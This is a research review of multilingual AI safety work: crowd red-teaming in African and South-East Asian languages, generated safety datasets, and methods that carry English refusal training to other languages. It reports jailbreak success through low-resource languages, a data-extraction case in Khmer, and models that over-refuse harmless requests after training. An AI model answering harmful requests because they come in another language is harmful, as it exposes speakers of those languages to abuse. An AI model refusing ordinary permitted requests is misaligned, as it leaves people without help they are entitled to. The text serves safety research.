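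Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) reports 42,329 submissions from 320 participants. The organisers kept 4,216 of them, about one in ten, and published them as a benchmark in July. They first removed incomplete entries and thousands of near-copies. Several language models then graded the rest on criteria such as evidence of harm and cultural specificity. The organisers then reran the prompts and kept only those that reliably produced the same failure. Because many entries were rejected as duplicates or for poor documentation, the one-in-ten figure does not measure how often attacks succeeded.

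According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 33.4% of the tests are in Swahili, 21.6% in Hausa, 14.1% in Yoruba and 9.3% in Igbo. Zulu has 6.4%, while Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan have between 3% and 4% each, with Akan lowest at 3.2%. Swahili has about 1,400 tests, compared with 135 for Akan. Zindi counts 18 languages, though some coverage mentions only these eight. The other ten and prompts that mix languages make up the remaining 5%, or roughly 210 tests.

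The prize pool was $5,000, or about $1.19 per validated test, excluding the organisers' costs. The figure was so low because Zindi offered only five prizes, from $400 to $2,000, and most participants earned nothing. By contrast, the image-model study budgeted an average of $120–150 for each student and supervisor.

tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) presents the benchmark as the work of native speakers. Many participants probably were native speakers, but the competition was open to everyone and its rules did not require them to speak the language they tested. The graders were models, too. Nothing in Zindi's account of the process shows that a native speaker checked the final tests.

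The choice of models also limits what the challenge can show. Zindi listed open models for African languages, some very small. The one for Zulu and Afrikaans, InkubaLM, has only 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The list did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which may fail in quite different ways.

As tech.africa points out, the organisers published the benchmark without results for any model. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the tests, because the organisers kept only prompts that had already caused a failure. Developers would have to run the benchmark on their own models to learn how safe those models are in Hausa or Akan.

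### From failures to training data

A stress-test closes a gap only if the developer turns the failures into training data, retrains the model and then tests it on prompts it has not seen. Without new prompts, a better score may only mean that the model has learned to refuse the old ones. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. It recommends having native speakers do the adversarial testing, and keeping test sets protected and regularly updated.

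There appears to be no published example of this whole process in a low-resource language, from either a laboratory or an open project. Companies may do it privately, but most public exercises stop after collecting and analysing the failures. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025) reports safety failures in Hausa and calls for tests of this kind before every release, but the model would still need retraining afterwards.

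Singapore held a second exercise, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), it tested whether apps leak confidential data, so it did not measure whether models had become less biased since 2024. In one early finding, a participant needed more than an hour to extract data from an app in English but got it immediately in Khmer.

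The Aya experiment comes closest to the full process, since Aakanksha and colleagues retrained a model on data built from native speakers' prompts and saw a large improvement when they retested it on the same dataset. However, they chose the 600 seed prompts without regard to whether the model had failed on them. They describe the test set as the dataset's unaltered prompts, so it may have included the seeds. The seeds would make up only about 11% of the prompts in the six languages, too few to account for most of the improvement. But the same writers wrote the other prompts from the same list of harms, so the retest was fairly easy.

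Unlike the Aya experiment, Azmi and colleagues' Indonesian experiment covered low-resource languages and kept its test prompts separate from its training prompts. Its training prompts also came from a list of harms rather than from observed failures. Still, the large safety gains in Javanese and Sundanese make it plausible that retraining on failures would work.

A retest cannot show improvement if the model already avoided harmful answers on every prompt before training. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 10,000 examples translated from English, of which people had corrected 3,000. They then tested it on 500 harmful Hausa prompts kept out of training. The model avoided harmful answers every time, both before and after training.

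The original model's perfect score reflected its poor Hausa. Another model, Gemini, rated 96.2% of the original model's replies to the harmful prompts as low quality, and the original model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. After supervised fine-tuning on all the examples, the quality score for replies to these prompts rose from 0.02 to 0.35 out of 1, but the share of harmless prompts the model refused also rose, from 9.6% to 24.5%. Adding DPO lowered that share to 11%, but the quality score fell back to 0.04.

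### Whether automated testing can replace native speakers

Automated testing is cheaper than human testing and can cover far more cases. Even IMDA, after running its exercise, called human testing and annotation "very resource-intensive" and began looking for ways to automate them. Developers can also repeat the same automated tests on each new model they release, without having to hire testers again.

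*Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) is the best answer so far to the usual objection that automated testers lack local knowledge. It drew that knowledge from local fact-checkers. The researchers collected 9,815 fact-checking articles, in English, Spanish and Hindi, about false claims circulating in the United States and India. Software grouped the claims into 501 recurring stories, and a language model used each story to write a test of whether other models would help spread disinformation. Several of the models tested complied more than 80% of the time in every combination of language and country.

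The claims were very local. When the researchers sorted them all into groups, 95% of the groups drew most of their claims from a single language and country. English-language claims from India differed clearly from those in the United States, so translating American tests, or even reusing them in English, would miss most of what circulates in India.

This method also has an advantage over human testers, because fact-checkers record falsehoods that people have actually spread, while a tester has to imagine what someone might ask for. Cuevas and colleagues argue that even professional translators can struggle to imitate real disinformation, because doing so takes psychological and social-media skill as well as knowledge of the culture. Native speakers do not necessarily have those skills.

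But the method still depends on people with local knowledge. Fact-checkers supplied the source material, and a member of the research team who knew the language and culture reviewed every test. The software let them test more with what they knew, which may be the most sensible use of automation. It could also generate variations on failures found by native-speaking testers and run those on each new model.

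The method also covers only disinformation, and it is likely to work worst where it is most needed, because it requires plenty of fact-checks in the language. Even for Spanish in the United States, the researchers found only 646 articles, compared with 2,633 in English. None of their three languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds. For a language with no fact-checking site, someone would first have to collect the local falsehoods, and it might be simpler to pay that person to test the model.

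## The case for generated data checked by native speakers

People who favour generated data think models should produce most of the data and native speakers should check samples of it. They do not generally claim that generated data is better than what native speakers write. Neuwinger and colleagues rate human stress-testing as the highest-quality option, but they object that it rarely reaches low-resource languages at scale, because recruiting is slow and costly and new models keep arriving in the meantime. *CultureGuard*, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, gives a similar reason for not hiring expert annotators in every region.

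The argument for generated data is therefore about coverage. If nobody is going to pay for thousands of native-authored prompts in Albanian, the realistic alternative to generated data may be no data. The Aya researchers combined native-authored and generated data by having a model expand a few hundred prompts from native speakers. Neuwinger and colleagues start from English prompts instead and use native speakers only as checkers.

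### How MSafeTemp turns one prompt into many

The MSafeTemp dataset, released in October 2026, is the most ambitious attempt so far. To illustrate how it was built, suppose that soup is dangerous and that models must refuse to help anyone make it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| English original | Explain how to make tomato soup for a birthday party. |
| Template | Explain how to make FORBIDDEN_DISH for a birthday party. |
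| Generic | Explain how to make onion soup for a birthday party. |
| Benign | Explain how to make banana bread for a birthday party. |
| Local | Explain how to make *supu ya pweza* for a birthday party. |

*Supu ya pweza* is an octopus soup from the East African coast. In the real dataset, the whole sentence would be in Swahili.

First, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT replaces the words that make a prompt harmful with slots labelled by type. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template still makes sense and keeps the original intent. Gemma then translates the text around the slots, and GPT-OSS checks the translation and flags phrases for repair. Gemma also writes two paraphrases, so each prompt has three templates per language.

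Gemma next fills the slots in three ways. Generic entries keep the request harmful but would make sense anywhere. Benign entries make the request harmless while keeping nearly the same wording, which helps measure over-refusal and train against it. Local entries come from a "cultural card", a list of groups, organisations, events and sensitive ideas for each language. Gemma also wrote the cards, and Google's Gemini checked them.

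Each template gets up to five generic fillings, producing up to 15 harmful versions of a prompt per language. Gemma rewrites the sentence around each filling, because pasting words in would break the grammar of a language like Zulu, where nouns change the form of the words around them. GPT-OSS then judges each result. The researchers chose a generator and a judge from different model families so that no model would judge its own output.

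Safety-trained models often refuse to translate or adapt harmful prompts, even for researchers who want to make models safer. The slots also reduce these refusals, because most of the work involves harmless text once the harmful words are removed.

Early versions of the automated judges sometimes described a prompt as harmful in their reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict, which caused most of the early rejections. The judges now give a separate yes or no on each criterion, and code combines the answers. The researchers also dropped an automatic grammar check after finding that most of the errors it flagged in German were not errors. Such a check would probably be unreliable in Yoruba too, because models have far less Yoruba text to learn from.

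The process turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, four-fifths of them for training. It turned another 200 English prompts into 216,486 test prompts in 60 languages. The prompts are less varied than these totals suggest, because they were all made from the same 2,700 English prompts. About two-thirds of the 44 languages are European, and only Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba come from sub-Saharan Africa.

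Only about 5% of the prompts are local versions. They cost more to make, and the judge found suitable local entries for just over a quarter of the templates. The dataset therefore consists mostly of translated prompts with generic contents, although it is described as containing "culturally authentic entities".

The method also drops prompts whose harm doesn't come from a few replaceable words. Its first step would therefore drop the Singapore tester's harmless-looking request for a conversation between three prisoners.

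### What training on the prompts achieved

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts, and general instruction data. They then applied DPO, using pairs of each fine-tuned model's own answers. The table gives results for four models that had safety training beforehand. Attack success and over-refusal are averaged across languages and measured on prompts built from HarmBench, the English collection that the researchers kept out of training. The last column is the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

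| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Apertus, a Swiss open model that some of the same researchers helped to build, had the best result. It became both safer and less prone to refuse harmless requests. Olmo went from being too permissive to being too cautious. Supervised fine-tuning raised its over-refusal rate to 28.4%, and DPO reversed only part of that increase, so the final model still refused about one harmless request in five.

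Llama's over-refusal rate barely changed on MSafeTemp's own harmless prompts, but it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal. The researchers found that about 20% of OR-Bench prompts are harmful, so even a perfect model would refuse some of them. Still, Llama may have learned to recognise MSafeTemp's style of harmless prompt better than harmless prompts in general.

All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in mathematics. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Apertus-8B held steady but the others lost about 5 to 8 points. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data partly caused the drop in mathematics. If so, a better data mixture might avoid much of the loss, but they have not yet shown this.

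Sixteen of the 60 test languages, including Hausa, Zulu, Nepali and Urdu, were absent from the training data. The models improved about as much in these languages as in the ones they had trained on. This is encouraging for coverage, but it also weakens the case for generating data in every language, since a developer might need data in far fewer than the 44 languages used for training.

Since the same process produced the training and test prompts, results on prompts from elsewhere are especially useful. The researchers also tested the models on the Aya Red-teaming prompts, which native speakers wrote. After training on the generated data, the base version of Apertus-8B, which had no earlier instruction or safety training, answered 0.1% of these prompts harmfully, down from 12.2%. Generated data can evidently prepare a model for prompts that people wrote. But almost any decent safety data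 might have helped a model with no safety training, and the Aya prompts are mostly in languages with plenty of text. The four models that already had safety training had little room to improve, since none answered more than 2.1% of the Aya prompts harmfully before the new training.

Another outside test, PolygloToxicityPrompts, measures toxic output in response to naturally written text. Apertus-8B's score got slightly worse, from 4.7 to 5.8, as did Llama's, from 4.4 to 6.1, while the other two models' scores improved. The training clearly taught the models to refuse requests like those in MSafeTemp, but its effect on other kinds of harm is less certain.

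### Whether the local versions add anything

The dataset allows comparison of generic and local versions of the same template. The local versions usually succeeded less often, whereas one would expect them to succeed more often if models were especially ignorant of local harms. Among seven leading open models, localising the HarmBench prompts lowered attack success for five, and localising the other set of test prompts lowered it for six. On HarmBench, localising lowered the rate from 13.1% to 5.9% for Apertus-70B but raised it from 10.1% to 12.4% for Apertus-8B.

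Gemma could reword a request when it put in a local entry, so these comparisons changed both the entry and the wording. The researchers repeated the process for Apertus-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B in twelve languages, keeping the wording fixed apart from necessary changes to the grammar. The choice of entry then made little difference to how often the models failed. Apertus failed 13.1% of the time with local entries and 11.2% with generic ones, while Olmo failed 13.3% and 14.0% of the time, respectively.

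Localizing the requests did affect which ones the models failed on. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of requests a model failed on in both versions by the number it failed on in at least one. The index was 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other. For every 100 requests that a model failed on in at least one version, it failed on both versions of 40 to 45, only the generic version of 30 to 33, and only the local version of 25 to 27. A developer who tested only generic prompts would have missed about a quarter of the failures.

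In a German example from Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B refused five generic versions of a request to encourage harassment, but complied when the request named a real far-right movement and used a local term of abuse. After training on MSafeTemp, it refused that version too.

They take the low overlap as evidence that local content exposes failures that translation misses. That may be right, but their own results point to another explanation, which is that these models are inconsistent and almost any change of filling would expose new failures. Olmo-3.1-32B failed on 13.7% of HarmBench templates with one generic filling per template, and failed at least once on 34.8% with all the generic fillings, up to five per template. So swapping one generic filling for another, such as onion soup for leek soup, also exposes many failures without any local knowledge.

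The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it did not compare two sets of generic entries in the same way. An overlap much higher than 0.40 to 0.45 would mean that the benefit came from local content, while a similar overlap would mean that it came from trying more versions. The experiment shows that local prompts are worth including in a test, but not that they are more useful than extra generic ones.

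The training results are also inconclusive because they compare each model before and after the full training, and local prompts were a small part of it.

### Generated data with even less checking

*CultureGuard* also produces local content automatically, but for training guard models. One model picks out English prompts tied to a particular culture, and another rewrites them for the target culture, still in English because the team found that open models work less well in other languages. Google Translate then translates the results. To catch errors, the pipeline translates each text back into English and discards it if its safety label has changed.

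This produced 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English. An earlier English-only guard model averaged 64.22 across a set of multilingual tests on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Most of the improvement came from plain translation, since training on translated examples raised the average to 81.69, and adapting the examples to each culture before translating them raised it only to 82.78.

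However, many of the test prompts were translated from English, which made them a weak test of cultural adaptation. Even on the Aya prompts, which native speakers wrote, adaptation raised the score only slightly, from 93.81 to 94.90. The adaptations also varied in quality. GPT-4o rated them 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the team noticed that the rewriting model sometimes made only superficial changes or none at all.

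*CultureGuard* presents its lack of human input as an advantage. The team did inspect a small subset by hand, but does not say that the inspectors were native speakers. Lemofouet and colleagues nevertheless say that the project used native speakers for validation, which makes the evidence for checked data look stronger than it is. None of the project's nine languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds.

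Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, worked with harder languages and did less work on the data. They used Google Translate to translate 29,604 English prompts from existing datasets into nine languages spoken in South-East Asia, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. They report no check by native speakers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe some of these prompts as locally sourced, but all of them came from the English datasets.

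The guard model that Shan and colleagues trained on 14,800 of the results caught 97% of the harmful prompts in their test set and had an F1 score of 98. Meta's LlamaGuard caught 49%. The new model's numbers look better than anything in MSafeTemp or *CultureGuard*, but the test was much easier. The training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and the harmless prompts all came from a different dataset than the harmful ones, so a classifier could score well partly by learning the style of each source. All the Lao prompts were also translated by Google Translate, so nobody knows how well the model would work on Lao written by people.

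*SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a rival guard model for South-East Asia, objects that machine translation is poor for many of the region's languages and often omits sensitive local subjects. In one of its examples, leading guard models failed to block a prompt that assumed all Indonesians were Muslim.

Careful filtering can remove some bad translations. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), Paul and colleagues used a large model to translate training data into Hindi while leaving computer code, formulas and web addresses unchanged. A second model compared each translation with the original and scored it from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format. They kept only examples with full marks on all five criteria, then checked that each answer still fitted its prompt.

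According to Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, so size can be a poor measure of a dataset's usefulness. *CultureGuard* used the same five criteria but set a pass mark of only 3.5 to lose as few examples as possible.

The Hindi result concerns alignment in general, however, so filtering might help less with refusals. It also depends on a judge that is strong in Hindi. A model that is weak in Hausa could approve bad translations and reject good ones, and filtering would then do little good. Even a perfect filter only removes examples, so it can't supply examples of local harms that the data lacks.

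### What native speakers have actually checked

Of these projects, only MSafeTemp reports a structured check by people who know the languages. Neuwinger and colleagues prepared a form with 40 prompts for each of the 60 languages. They looked for unpaid volunteers who were native or fluent speakers and had professional experience in fields such as AI safety or content moderation. So far they have 15 completed forms covering 11 languages, with 600 judgments on 440 different prompts. This is a tiny sample of a dataset with about two million prompts, and the small number of forms gives some support to their point that recruiting people is hard.

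The reviewers rated the prompts an average of 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They called 19% of the benign labels wrong and were unsure about another 12%, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful to them.

Wrong benign labels affect training as well as the measurement of over-refusal. The training data pairs benign prompts with helpful answers, so a harmful prompt mislabeled as benign could teach a model to help with something it should refuse. GPT-OSS-120B also checked the answers, which reduces this risk, but it had approved the prompts that the reviewers disputed.

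Even the 91% may be slightly too high. The form displayed the label and asked whether it was correct, and people may be more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose the same one themselves. The two Ukrainian reviewers also disagreed with each other, giving the same verdict on only 27 of 40 prompts.

The choice of languages is a more serious weakness. Ten of the 11 are European and the other is Chinese. Nobody checked Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic, Bengali or Hausa, so the averages are very little guide to quality in the languages that most need help. Quality varied even within Europe. The one Greek reviewer gave the prompts only 3.38 for naturalness and 3.23 for cultural fit, and Gemma may well do worse in Amharic.

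The cultural cards received even less human attention. The researchers corrected cards by hand for a few languages they knew and left the rest to Gemma and Gemini. The local content therefore consists of what one model had learned about each culture, minus what another model rejected. A slur or an old grievance that neither model has learned will be missing from both the training data and the test. A developer could train a model on MSafeTemp and get an excellent score even if the model mishandles that slur.

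Checking finished prompts would not solve this, because reviewers see only the prompts that were generated. Native speakers would probably be more useful earlier, working on the cards. MSafeTemp's larger collection has roughly 42,000 prompts per language, far too many for anyone to read. A typical card has only 37 entries, and a typical entry appears in the data 57 times. Correcting one entry would therefore improve dozens of prompts, and native speakers could add missing entries at the same time. The Swahili card is the shortest in that collection, with 19 entries, and five of them supply 77% of the local content. A few Swahili speakers could probably double the card's length in a day.

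## The case for carrying English safety training over to other languages

A model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in Swahili. Supporters of transfer argue that if such a model understands the Swahili, it lacks only the link between understanding the request and refusing it. Developers would then need only a way to make the model treat the Swahili request as it treats the English one. They might be able to do this with translated prompts alone, without thousands of Swahili refusals written by native speakers or anyone else.

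### How a model represents a refusal

The pattern Aziz and colleagues found, which marks a prompt as harmful and helps cause refusals, is simple to calculate. For each prompt, one layer of the model (a stage in its processing) produces a list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the space of possible lists, and a prompt's position along it gives a single score. Safety-trained models tend to refuse prompts with high scores.

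Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 6, and that in English harmful prompts score 10 on average and harmless ones 2. In Swahili, harmful prompts score 5 and harmless ones 1. The model still separates the two kinds, but it answers the harmful Swahili prompts because they score below 6. Raising their scores would fix the problem. If both kinds scored 1 in Swahili, raising the scores enough to refuse harmful prompts would make the model refuse harmless ones too, so it would first have to learn to tell them apart.

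### How much carries over without help

The simplest form of transfer is to do the safety training in English and hope it carries over to other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with RefusEU, their dataset of model-written refusals in 12 European languages. They applied DPO, with different mixtures of languages, to two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) whose refusals other developers had largely removed. The table gives the average attack success rate in the six languages they class as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

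| Training languages | Training examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is not enough. Results from the larger model support this conclusion, since its attack success rate in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training. But the twelve-language mixture had twelve times as much data as the English-only set, which may explain part of its advantage. On the smaller model, English-only training did better than the twelve-language mixture. It also made that model safer in Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian than training on each of those languages did.

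After English-only training, however, the smaller model often replied in English to people writing in Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe, but it is little use to someone who can't read English.

These six languages also have far more digital text than Swahili, where English safety training can do almost nothing. When Bu and colleagues applied DPO in English to Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from China, its share of safe answers in Swahili rose only from 6.1% to 7.2%. The methods below try to improve the transfer from English to other languages.

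### Self-distillation

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses a model's behaviour in English to correct its behaviour in other languages. The method runs two copies of the same model, a "student" and a "teacher". The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The English version helps trigger the model's safety training, so the teacher is more likely to refuse.

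One of the copies then writes an answer. At each step, both copies assign probabilities to the possible next words, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's while the teacher stays fixed. A word gets more weight when the teacher is confident about what should come next and the student gives that choice a low probability, so words that express the refusal tend to get more weight.

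The method needs translated harmful requests but no prewritten answers. The researchers trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested on those four languages and six others. They used MultiJail, the set of 315 prompts that Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate, and counted irrelevant or incoherent answers as failures. With the student writing the answers, Llama-3-8B's failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, although neither language was in the training data. The model's scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics held steady or rose slightly.

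Qwen-3-8B did much worse in Swahili. Its failure rate fell only from 94.9% to 63.8% in the better of two versions of the method. Most of the remaining failures were invalid answers (57.1% of all answers) rather than unsafe ones (6.7%). The model could reason safely in English but often could not write a usable Swahili reply, because it barely knows the language and transferring safety training does not teach it.

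In another test, the researchers gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the instruction. Llama-3-8B's average failure rate was 11.6%, compared with 2.0% for the full method, and its score on the knowledge test fell from 48.2 to 18.6. This fits the idea that the model learns more from its own English behaviour than from ready-made refusals.

### A consistency loss

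Bu and colleagues work on the prompt instead of the answer. They start with ordinary DPO in English and add translations of the prompts but not the answers. The model reads every version of a prompt, and the method takes the model's internal representation of each version at the last word. It then reduces these vectors to fewer dimensions and scales them to the same length, so that they differ only in direction.

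If the model represented every version in the same way, all the directions would coincide. To measure how close they are, the method calculates the singular values of the set, σ₁ to σₘ, which describe how the representations spread over independent directions. When they all point the same way, only the largest value, σ₁, is above zero. The added loss is:

loss = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / ( exp(σ₁/τ) + … + exp(σₘ/τ) ) ]

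The constant τ controls how sharply the loss favours the largest singular value. With two languages and τ set to 1, perpendicular representations have singular values of 1 and 1, and the loss is 0.69. If they point the same way, the values are 1.41 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.22. Training therefore pulls the Swahili prompt's representation towards that of its English equivalent, while DPO teaches the model to refuse the English prompt.

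The researchers used 2,835 English examples and had GPT-4o translate the prompts into nine languages. The share of safe answers from Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 6.1% to 92.8% in Swahili and from 12.2% to 97.2% in Kurdish. On MultiJail, the average attack success rate in five languages outside the training data fell from 8.1% to 0.5%, although English DPO alone lowered it to 3.6%. Neuwinger and colleagues, who used generated data, also saw safety gains in languages they had not trained on.

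Training a model to represent languages more similarly may weaken its multilingual knowledge. Qwen's average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2 to 52.7, though Google's Gemma-2-9B improved from 49.3 to 54.6. Applying the loss at a middle layer of Qwen preserved more of its multilingual knowledge but gave a smaller safety gain. Bu and colleagues point out that the method can only spread the safety training it is combined with, so weak English training limits the result in every language.

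### Reward-gap optimisation

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's preference between a safe and an unsafe answer as the thing to transfer. They measure it as a "reward gap":

gap = log p(safe answer) / length of safe answer − log p(unsafe answer) / length of unsafe answer

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers are often longer than refusals. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the safe answer strongly in English, with an average gap of 1.58, but hardly at all in Swahili, where the average gap was 0.05. It failed on 9% of the English prompts and 57% of the Swahili ones.

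Training multiplies the gap in the target language by a constant, then minimises the squared difference between the result and the gap that a frozen copy of the model has in English. A second term keeps the model's representations of English prompts close to where they started. Each example has its own English gap to match, so the model learns how strongly to prefer the safe answer in each case.

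Unlike the other two methods, this one needs answers in every language, but not many. Zhao and colleagues took 100 English prompts with paired answers and used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. After training, Llama's average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0% across English and five of those languages. In Swahili it fell from 37.8% to 10.8%, while ordinary DPO on the same translated data left it at 37.1%. The method also held up better than competing methods when the researchers used weaker translation models, which is useful for languages that machines translate badly.

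Zhao and colleagues report that the method also worked on Qwen-2.5-7B. But when Bu and colleagues ran it on the same model with their own data, only 4.4% of the Swahili answers were safe, slightly fewer than before training. They caution that the change of data may have put the method at a disadvantage.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B, before any new training, failed on 14.6% of MultiJail's Swahili prompts, while Bu and colleagues found that it failed on 7.0%. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as failures.

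A larger gap in the evidence is over-refusal. The main results for all three methods cover harmful prompts and general ability, but not how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound sensitive. Tests of mathematics or general knowledge would not detect such refusals, so some of the safety gains may come from models becoming too cautious.

### Whether models recognise the harm

The case depends on the claim that models recognise harmful requests in languages where they fail to refuse them. The best evidence comes from Aziz and colleagues, who found that three open models refused only about half as many harmful prompts in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The models still refused 78.9% in medium-resource languages. The drop also varied by model, with Gemma-2-9B refusing 70.3% of the harmful prompts in low-resource languages, compared with 32.5% for Llama-3.1-8B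 and 28.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Yet the models usually distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Along the direction calculated from high-resource languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time in most languages. But as in the Swahili example above, the harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored too low to trigger many refusals.

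Strengthening the signal restored many refusals, which makes this evidence stronger than a correlation. Low-resource languages needed a bigger push than high-resource ones.

Their repair strengthens the signal only for prompts that a small classifier labels harmful. Without any examples from the target language, it helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, it beat the original model in every low-resource language tested. For Gemma, examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the others, so a developer might not need new examples for each language.

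But the repaired Qwen still refused only 32.2% of harmful prompts in Amharic, up from 4.4%. Across the six low-resource languages, the classifier had correctly labelled as harmful about two-thirds of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered. In those cases, detecting the harm and strengthening the signal were not enough to produce a refusal.

### The evidence from four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* is much more pessimistic about transfer. Its authors built LoDNA, a set of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, from an English collection called Do-Not-Answer. Native speakers corrected an initial translation from Google Translate. Native speakers among the authors then adapted these literal translations to the local culture and checked one another's work.

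The researchers calculated the direction from harmless to harmful prompts in English and measured how much of that difference remained in each African language. In the invented example, the difference is 8 points in English and 4 in Swahili, so Swahili retains 50% of it. In the real models, the figure was below 10% for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in the main results, and about 27% for the other, Swahili in Llama. Half of all the measurements were negative, meaning that in those cases harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

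Localising the prompts made little difference. The similarity between literal and localised prompts within each language was between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means an identical direction.

Most of this is compatible with Aziz and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measure different things. Aziz and colleagues asked whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones in the same language, while the LoDNA researchers asked how large that difference is compared with English. Suppose harmful Swahili prompts score 1.5 and harmless ones 1, a difference only 6% as large as in English. If the scores vary little, they still separate the prompts almost perfectly. The LoDNA researchers suggest that models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal, which is close to Aziz and colleagues' explanation.

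The negative results are harder to reconcile. Both studies cover Amharic in Llama, where the LoDNA researchers measured about −7.5%. If harmful prompts score lower on average, the score should not separate them in the right direction. But Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance in every low-resource language they tested.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. For Llama, Aziz and colleagues used the tenth layer, where removing the signal reduced refusals most, while the main LoDNA results come from the sixteenth. The studies also used different prompts, and one pooled ten languages to find its direction while the other used only English. The LoDNA researchers also warn that models break Amharic words into many small fragments, which could distort the measurements.

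In another LoDNA result, the models had only about a 1% chance of producing a standard refusal, but that figure covers a fixed list of phrases and misses refusals worded differently. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read whole answers and found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts.

Aziz and colleagues have the better evidence on whether transfer can work, since they changed the signal and saw refusals return. But they did not test Twi or Hausa. The LoDNA results are a reason to expect less from transfer in those two languages, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

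### Harms missing from English training

Even perfect transfer copies only what English safety training contains. Zhao and colleagues defend this transfer by arguing that safety guidelines are universal principles. That argument is reasonable for bomb-making, but much less so for local harms.

A Hausa request may contain an insult whose literal English translation sounds friendly. In self-distillation, the teacher would then receive a harmless English request and might help with it, and the student would learn to do the same. The consistency loss would pull the Hausa request towards the harmless English one. Either method could therefore weaken a correct refusal the model had already learned in Hausa. Nobody appears to have tested for this.

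The usual reply is that a model does not learn a separate refusal for every harm. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that refusals share a similar direction across safety-trained languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that models handling both images and text became safer in other languages after training on English safety data alone, with updates only to a small set of units linked to safety in several languages. If one mechanism handles many harms, a model may refuse a local harm that never appeared in its safety training, as long as it recognises the harm. In the Aya experiment, training only on global harms also cut harmful answers about local ones by 59%.

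Aziz and colleagues offer some further support. Their best classifier for Gemma, calibrated on at most one example, averaged 90% accuracy across harmful and harmless prompts from IndoSafety, the Indonesian dataset. However, more than half of IndoSafety consists of localised English prompts, so many of its harms would resemble those in English training data.

Researchers also disagree about how far models represent safety separately from the language of the prompt. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds that the assumption that they do so needs qualifying.

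The case for carrying over English safety training is strongest for local versions of familiar harms, such as hatred of an ethnic group that English safety data never mentions. A model may know from pre-training that the group exists and that people insult it. But if the model has never learned a slur or taboo, the refusal mechanism has nothing to act on, and someone who knows the harm has to supply that knowledge.

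### The work that native speakers still do

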